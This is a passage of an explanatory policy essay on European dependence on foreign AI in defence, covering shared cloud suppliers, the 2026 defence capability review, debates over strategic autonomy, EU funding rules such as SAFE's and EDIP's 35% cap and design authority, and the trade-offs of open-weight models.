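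Many systems can also depend on one supplier. Suppose Europe had five competing makers of reconnaissance drones, all of which trained their models with the same cloud provider. A survey of drone manufacturers would suggest a healthy choice of suppliers, but one decision by the cloud provider could affect all five. The provider might also support logistics planning and cyber defence. It could then appear as a moderate risk in separate KSA reports on AI, cloud and sensor networks, without anyone assessing the combined risk.

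The Agency could address this by tracing the suppliers of several military systems back through all seven parts and looking for names that recur. However, companies may be reluctant to give the information it would need, including the names of their subcontractors and the terms of their software licences.

### The defence cloud in the 2026 review

On 17 November 2026, defence ministers endorsed eight opportunities for cooperation that came from the latest CARD. The Nordic Defence Sector report on the meeting lists three strategic enablers: space-based early warning, strategic air transport and a secure, federated cloud architecture for defence. The other five are cruise missiles, long-range rocket artillery, unmanned ground vehicles, protection against drones and long-range surface-to-air missiles. AI is not listed separately, although the unmanned vehicles and the defences against drones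 might well use it.

A federated cloud connects separate clouds through common rules, so that each country can keep control of its own part while sharing data with the others. This could help one army's drone use images that another army collected. Whether it would reduce foreign dependence depends on who owns the data centres, who runs the software and whose laws apply to them. The term "federated" does not settle these questions, since a federation could consist entirely of services from American companies. "Secure" might mean protection from both foreign control and hackers, or only from hackers.

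Cloud was already a KSA topic in 2021, under the name "Military Application of Cloud Technologies". The Agency has published nothing that connects that assessment with the 2026 review, and ministers could have reached the same choice without a KSA report, because the idea had other sources. Tactical cloud infrastructure is among the OSRA research priorities, and the EDF supports work on "combat clouds" that connect forces on land, at sea and in the air. NATO has a similar aim. AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026) quotes an American official who described a federated, alliance-wide cloud by 2030.

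The review also recommends that governments consider cooperation while they are planning a capability, before each has defined its needs separately. This matters for a cloud because once several ministries have signed long contracts with different providers, moving their data to a common system could be slow and expensive.

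## The dispute over how independent Europe should be in military AI

Governments and analysts disagree mainly over how much foreign AI Europe's armed forces can safely rely on, and how much speed, money or American goodwill they should give up to reduce that reliance. Since 2021 the EU has partly answered these questions in law by setting conditions for receiving its defence funding. These conditions bind companies, whereas KSA reports are only advisory.

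### Fighting without American models

Some of the most ambitious demands come from *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, a brief by Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder that the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, Estonia, published in November (ICDS, 2026). It argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States. Its main concern is advanced models, which armies would use to coordinate operations across every domain of warfare. It calls for Europe to build an entire AI ecosystem of its own.

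The brief also argues that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States could fall short of European armies' own rules on safety or accountability, a risk that neither timely deliveries nor stockpiles would remove. NATO members had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of AI, and Europeans assumed that the American weapons they bought would comply with them. According to the brief, the second Trump administration has set aside many of these concerns in its competition with China, and the Pentagon now puts speed first.

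Another concern is that Europe could lose access to American technology. In an October brief, also from ICDS (2026), Tevian Thomson cites restrictions in June 2026 on foreign access to advanced American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Thomson also reports that the Dutch State Secretary for Defence has called for a fully operational alternative to Palantir, an American company whose software armed forces use to analyse data. The June restrictions are a precedent, but they do not prove that the United States would cut off an ally's army during a war.

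Thomson divides AI into three layers: infrastructure and data, models, and applications. In his view, strategic autonomy requires control over all three or uninterrupted access to them. A ministry could secure access through a good contract with a reliable foreign supplier, which would be much cheaper than building a European substitute. The November brief recommends going further, on the grounds that Europe can no longer take American reliability for granted.

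### The American complaint and the NATO argument

Washington objected to European independence well before the current models existed. On 1 May 2019, two American under secretaries, Ellen Lord at the Pentagon and Andrea Thompson at the State Department, wrote to Federica Mogherini, then the EU's High Representative. Santopinto (2025) cites their letter in *The Involvement of Third-Country Entities in EU Defence Industrial Policies* when describing the American reaction to the planned EDF. The United States and the United Kingdom considered the EDF's conditions protectionist. They lobbied unsuccessfully for it to be more open to companies from NATO countries outside the EU, or at least to those companies' European subsidiaries.

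In response to the wider fear that autonomy would damage NATO, Domecq, then head of the Agency, argued that Washington wanted Europe to carry more of the defence burden and that a more capable EU would strengthen the alliance's European pillar. This is a good reply to the military objection, but it does not address the commercial one. A European army with its own AI could be a better ally while buying less from American companies.

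Daniel Fiott, a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, accepts in his October 2026 essay *Defence* that both effects are likely. He writes that American officials who are tired of Europe's dependence are right, even if they dislike the prospect of losing contracts. He considers it misleading to begin the debate with defence spending, since European allies already spend well over €400 billion a year. In his view, the central problem is that they still rely on the United States for the capabilities behind modern joint operations, for industrial capacity in a long war, and for much of NATO's command structure.

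On this view, a government could become more dependent while raising its defence budget, for instance by spending the increase on American command software. Fiott also sees an intellectual dependence, because many governments still assume that American support will continue indefinitely even though Washington has told Europeans to take primary responsibility for their conventional defence. His argument makes a strong case for reducing dependence over time, but it does not establish that AI should come first, and he expects Europe to need time even to develop its own strategic awareness.

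### Weapons now or control later

Central European and Baltic governments have the most urgent reason to resist strict rules. According to Santopinto, they accept that EU money should favour European control, but they fear a wider war by 2030 and doubt that European industry can always meet the most pressing needs in time. They therefore want EU programmes to stay open to equipment from allies such as the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Many also hope that buying American equipment will help keep American forces committed to their defence.

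Santopinto, who would himself prefer strict rules for the EU's long-term programmes, sets out three replies from governments such as France:

- EU money spent on foreign equipment strengthens the competitors of European industry, so the shortage that justified the purchase continues.
- American factories are also under strain, and in a crisis they would supply their own forces first.
- A foreign government can restrict how a buyer uses its weapons, as Ukraine found with equipment from NATO countries.

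Fiott's essay reports that the United States has delayed or cancelled deliveries of Tomahawk, Patriot and HIMARS weapons, which lends some support to the argument about factories. Ukraine's experience is more ambiguous. Western restrictions limited what Ukraine's forces could do, but the country would hardly have been better off refusing the weapons.

An AI supplier can deliver a copy of a model within hours, but running it for many customers takes computing power, which can run out. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An army that rented a foreign model could face a similar shortage in a crisis, even if no one intended to cut it off.

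Cost is a further objection to full independence. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), the newest EU scheme, has €1.5 billion until the end of 2027, including €300 million for Ukraine's defence industry. It must cover many kinds of equipment, so it could hardly finance a complete AI ecosystem. Money for European chip factories and data centres would have to come mainly from national budgets or private investors, and whatever governments spent on them would not be available for air defence. These limits are a reason to remove the most dangerous dependencies first, which is roughly the purpose of the KSA process.

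### What the funding rules require

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) established the EDF, which pays for research and development. Companies normally have to be based in the EU or Norway to take part. According to Santopinto, a foreign company's European subsidiary can join if its host government guarantees that its management is European and that intellectual property, control over exports and sensitive information from the project will stay in the EU. The EU-Japan Centre explains that the limits on foreign control normally apply to subcontractors too. An American AI company could therefore join a project through a German subsidiary if the German government gave these guarantees, but it could not freely transfer the results to the United States.

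In 2023 the EU also applied conditions to joint purchases of equipment, through a temporary scheme called EDIRPA. The scheme screened foreign-controlled companies and required at least 65% of a product's components, by cost, to come from the EU. Security Action for Europe (SAFE) followed in 2025 and lends member states up to €150 billion, mostly for joint purchases. Santopinto describes it as building partly on EDIRPA's rules. For SAFE purchases, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) limits components from outside the EU, Ukraine and the associated countries of the European Economic Area to 35% of the estimated cost of a product's components. Foreign-controlled companies based in the EU can take part after an investment screening or with guarantees that a member state has verified.

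The European Parliament and Council's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) has the same 35% cap but does not count Ukrainian components as European. It also requires design authority, which is the power to decide on and change a product's design without a foreign state's permission. SAFE requires this only for some products.

All these rules apply to EU money. A ministry that wants an American AI system can still buy one from its own budget.

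### A drone that passes the test

This example uses invented prices to show what the 35% cap measures. Two reconnaissance drones each contain components worth €100,000, and both need an AI chip to recognise targets.

| Component | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and motors | €40,000, European | €40,000, foreign |
| Camera and radio | €35,000, European | €35,000, European |
| Battery and other parts | €20,000, European | €20,000, European |
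| AI chip | €5,000, foreign | €5,000, European |
| Foreign share | 5%: passes | 40%: fails |

Drone A passes easily, although it cannot do its job without the foreign chip. The chip would have to cost more than €51,000, about ten times its actual price, for the drone to exceed the cap. Drone B fails, even if several European companies could supply a new airframe within weeks. A cost share shows where the money goes, which is useful for supporting European factories, but it is a poor guide to how hard a part is to replace.

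The measure is even weaker for software. SAFE does not define a component, and its preamble only allows the Commission to issue guidance on the calculation. If the manufacturer downloaded a foreign AI model free of charge, the model would add nothing to the foreign share. A foreign cloud service used to train the model would also add nothing, because it is not part of the finished drone.

The chip supplier would probably avoid the ownership rules as well. SAFE applies them to a subcontractor only if it provides critical inputs, receives at least 15% of the contract's value and needs access to classified information. EDIP excludes component suppliers from its definition of a subcontractor, whatever their share. Both programmes ban components from countries that contravene the EU's security and defence interests, but neither regulation lists those countries.

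The design authority requirement covers control over the design, which the cap does not measure. The manufacturer of drone A would need the legal power to replace the chip and alter the design around it. American export controls could be an obstacle, because a single American component can give Washington a say over the export of the whole system. *The 35% rule and design authority* (2026), a guide to EDIP by the law firm CMS, advises companies subject to such controls to check whether a foreign licensor holds an effective veto. If one does, drone A fails the requirement despite its 5% share.

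The European Commission regards this freedom as a lesson from Ukraine. Its *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) connects control over design with the ability to adapt weapons quickly and use them without foreign restrictions. This matters particularly for AI, since an army may need to change a model overnight.

However, a company might meet the final conditions on design authority in SAFE and EDIP even if nobody in Europe makes a suitable replacement chip. The conditions require an ability to decide, including the legal authority to substitute or remove restricted components. An earlier definition from the European Parliament tied design authority to ownership of intellectual property, mastery of the technology and substitute components from the EU, but the final conditions include none of these. Finding out whether a European supplier exists would take an industrial survey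 of the kind that a KSA report contains.

### How SAFE treats AI

SAFE divides equipment into two categories and requires design authority only for category two, which includes artificial intelligence, electronic warfare and larger drones. Category one includes small drones, ammunition, missiles and cyber. According to the preamble, the extra condition is for products whose technologies are not widely available in the EU and may be hard to replace. The Council of the European Union thus applied its strictest condition where European suppliers are likely to be weakest. A foreign veto would do the most damage for these products, but a ministry may also struggle to find an AI product that qualifies.

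It is unclear which category covers a small drone with AI on board. The drone belongs in category one, but its recognition software arguably belongs in category two, and the regulation does not define artificial intelligence. If a ministry treats the software as part of the drone, only the cost cap and the general rules on suppliers apply. If it buys the software separately, the design authority condition may apply. Commercial software could be exempt from that condition, since SAFE lets governments set "appropriate eligibility conditions" for goods that are not strictly defence products.

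EDIP has no such categories, so its design-authority condition covers AI in small drones too. Its one special exception is a grace period for the production of ammunition and missiles, which does not extend to AI. A company producing ammunition or missiles can instead obtain a binding commitment that it will gain full control of the design by the end of 2033. CMS calls such a commitment from a foreign government unprecedented.

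### Do downloadable models reduce dependence?

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and, if the licence allows, modify it. Europe could use such models to gain independence without first matching the leading American laboratories.

The loss of quality would be modest if measured by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both indexes measure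 general ability, so they do not show how the models would perform on military tasks.

An army that downloads a model such as Kimi or Ergo keeps its access, because neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off the army's copy remotely. The army can train the model further on secret data and keep the result. An openly licensed model may also satisfy the design-authority condition more easily than a closed American model that customers may use but not alter.

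The army would still need chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take eight chips with 200 gigabytes each, and serving many users would take more. A model of this size belongs in a data centre, where it could help with planning or intelligence, and the drone would need a much smaller one.

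A model is easier to obtain than to trust. An army can read ordinary source code line by line, but not a model's billions of learned numbers. Tests might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Running the model on an isolated network would stop it from sending data abroad, but not from giving bad advice. The ban on components from countries that contravene EU security interests could also cover a Chinese model, if the authorities considered the model a component and China such a country. By Raschka's measure, a ministry that chose the American model instead would give up about three months of progress.

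Downloading a model also does not guarantee access to the next version. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If no better open model appeared for another year, an army that relied on it would be about 15 months behind. That might be tolerable for summarising reports but dangerous in cyber defence, where an opponent may be using the newest model. Downloadable models therefore protect well against a sudden cut-off, but Europe would still depend on foreign developers for better models unless it could train comparable ones itself.

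### Whose independence?

European states disagree about which of them would gain from greater independence. Central and Eastern European states generally have small defence industries and, according to Santopinto, tend to see design authority as a benefit for Western European companies. Italy and Sweden, whose companies work closely with British and American ones, are wary of French and German dominance. Poland opposed the condition in 2025 because it wanted to buy foreign equipment quickly and acquire the technology with it. Santopinto expects Poland to become more receptive once it has built up its own industry.

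Their suspicion has some basis in the legal texts. SAFE and EDIP prohibit design restrictions by countries outside the programmes, but not by another member state. If a French company owned the model in a Polish drone, Poland might need that company's permission to change it, even though the EU would consider the drone sovereign. Joint programmes could reduce this problem if every participating government received the right to modify the product. EDIP requires at least three countries for a joint purchase, but its design-authority condition does not give each of them that right.

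Established companies and new ones also have different interests. European defence firms asked for the design-authority condition, which protects their products from foreign competition. The European Commission counts more than 230 defence start-ups founded in Europe since February 2022 and hopes they will complement the established firms with faster, software-led development. It plans to provide up to €1.5 billion until 2027 for an innovation scheme that supports them. Start-ups may find the rules harder to meet because they have fewer lawyers to examine licences and suppliers, and a foreign investor with decisive influence could put their eligibility at risk.

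ICDS sees a need for European "neo-primes", young AI companies that can serve as main defence contractors. But these companies mostly make applications, and they depend on models and infrastructure from elsewhere. If a ministry replaced Palantir with a European company, the new software could still run on an American model in an American cloud.

The Agency and the Commission both influence which dependencies receive attention. The European Parliament and Council's rules for EDIP require the programme to be consistent with the capability priorities that governments agree through the Agency, and with the opportunities for cooperation found in CARD. The article on the programme's objectives does not mention KSA. Under SAFE, the Commission assesses national spending plans and is to call on the Agency's expertise "where appropriate". The Commission also intends to strengthen its own monitoring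 of defence technology, in cooperation with the Agency. Defence ministries keep the formal right to set military priorities, but the Commission has more influence over how the conditions on EU money work in practice, including any guidance on how to count foreign chips.
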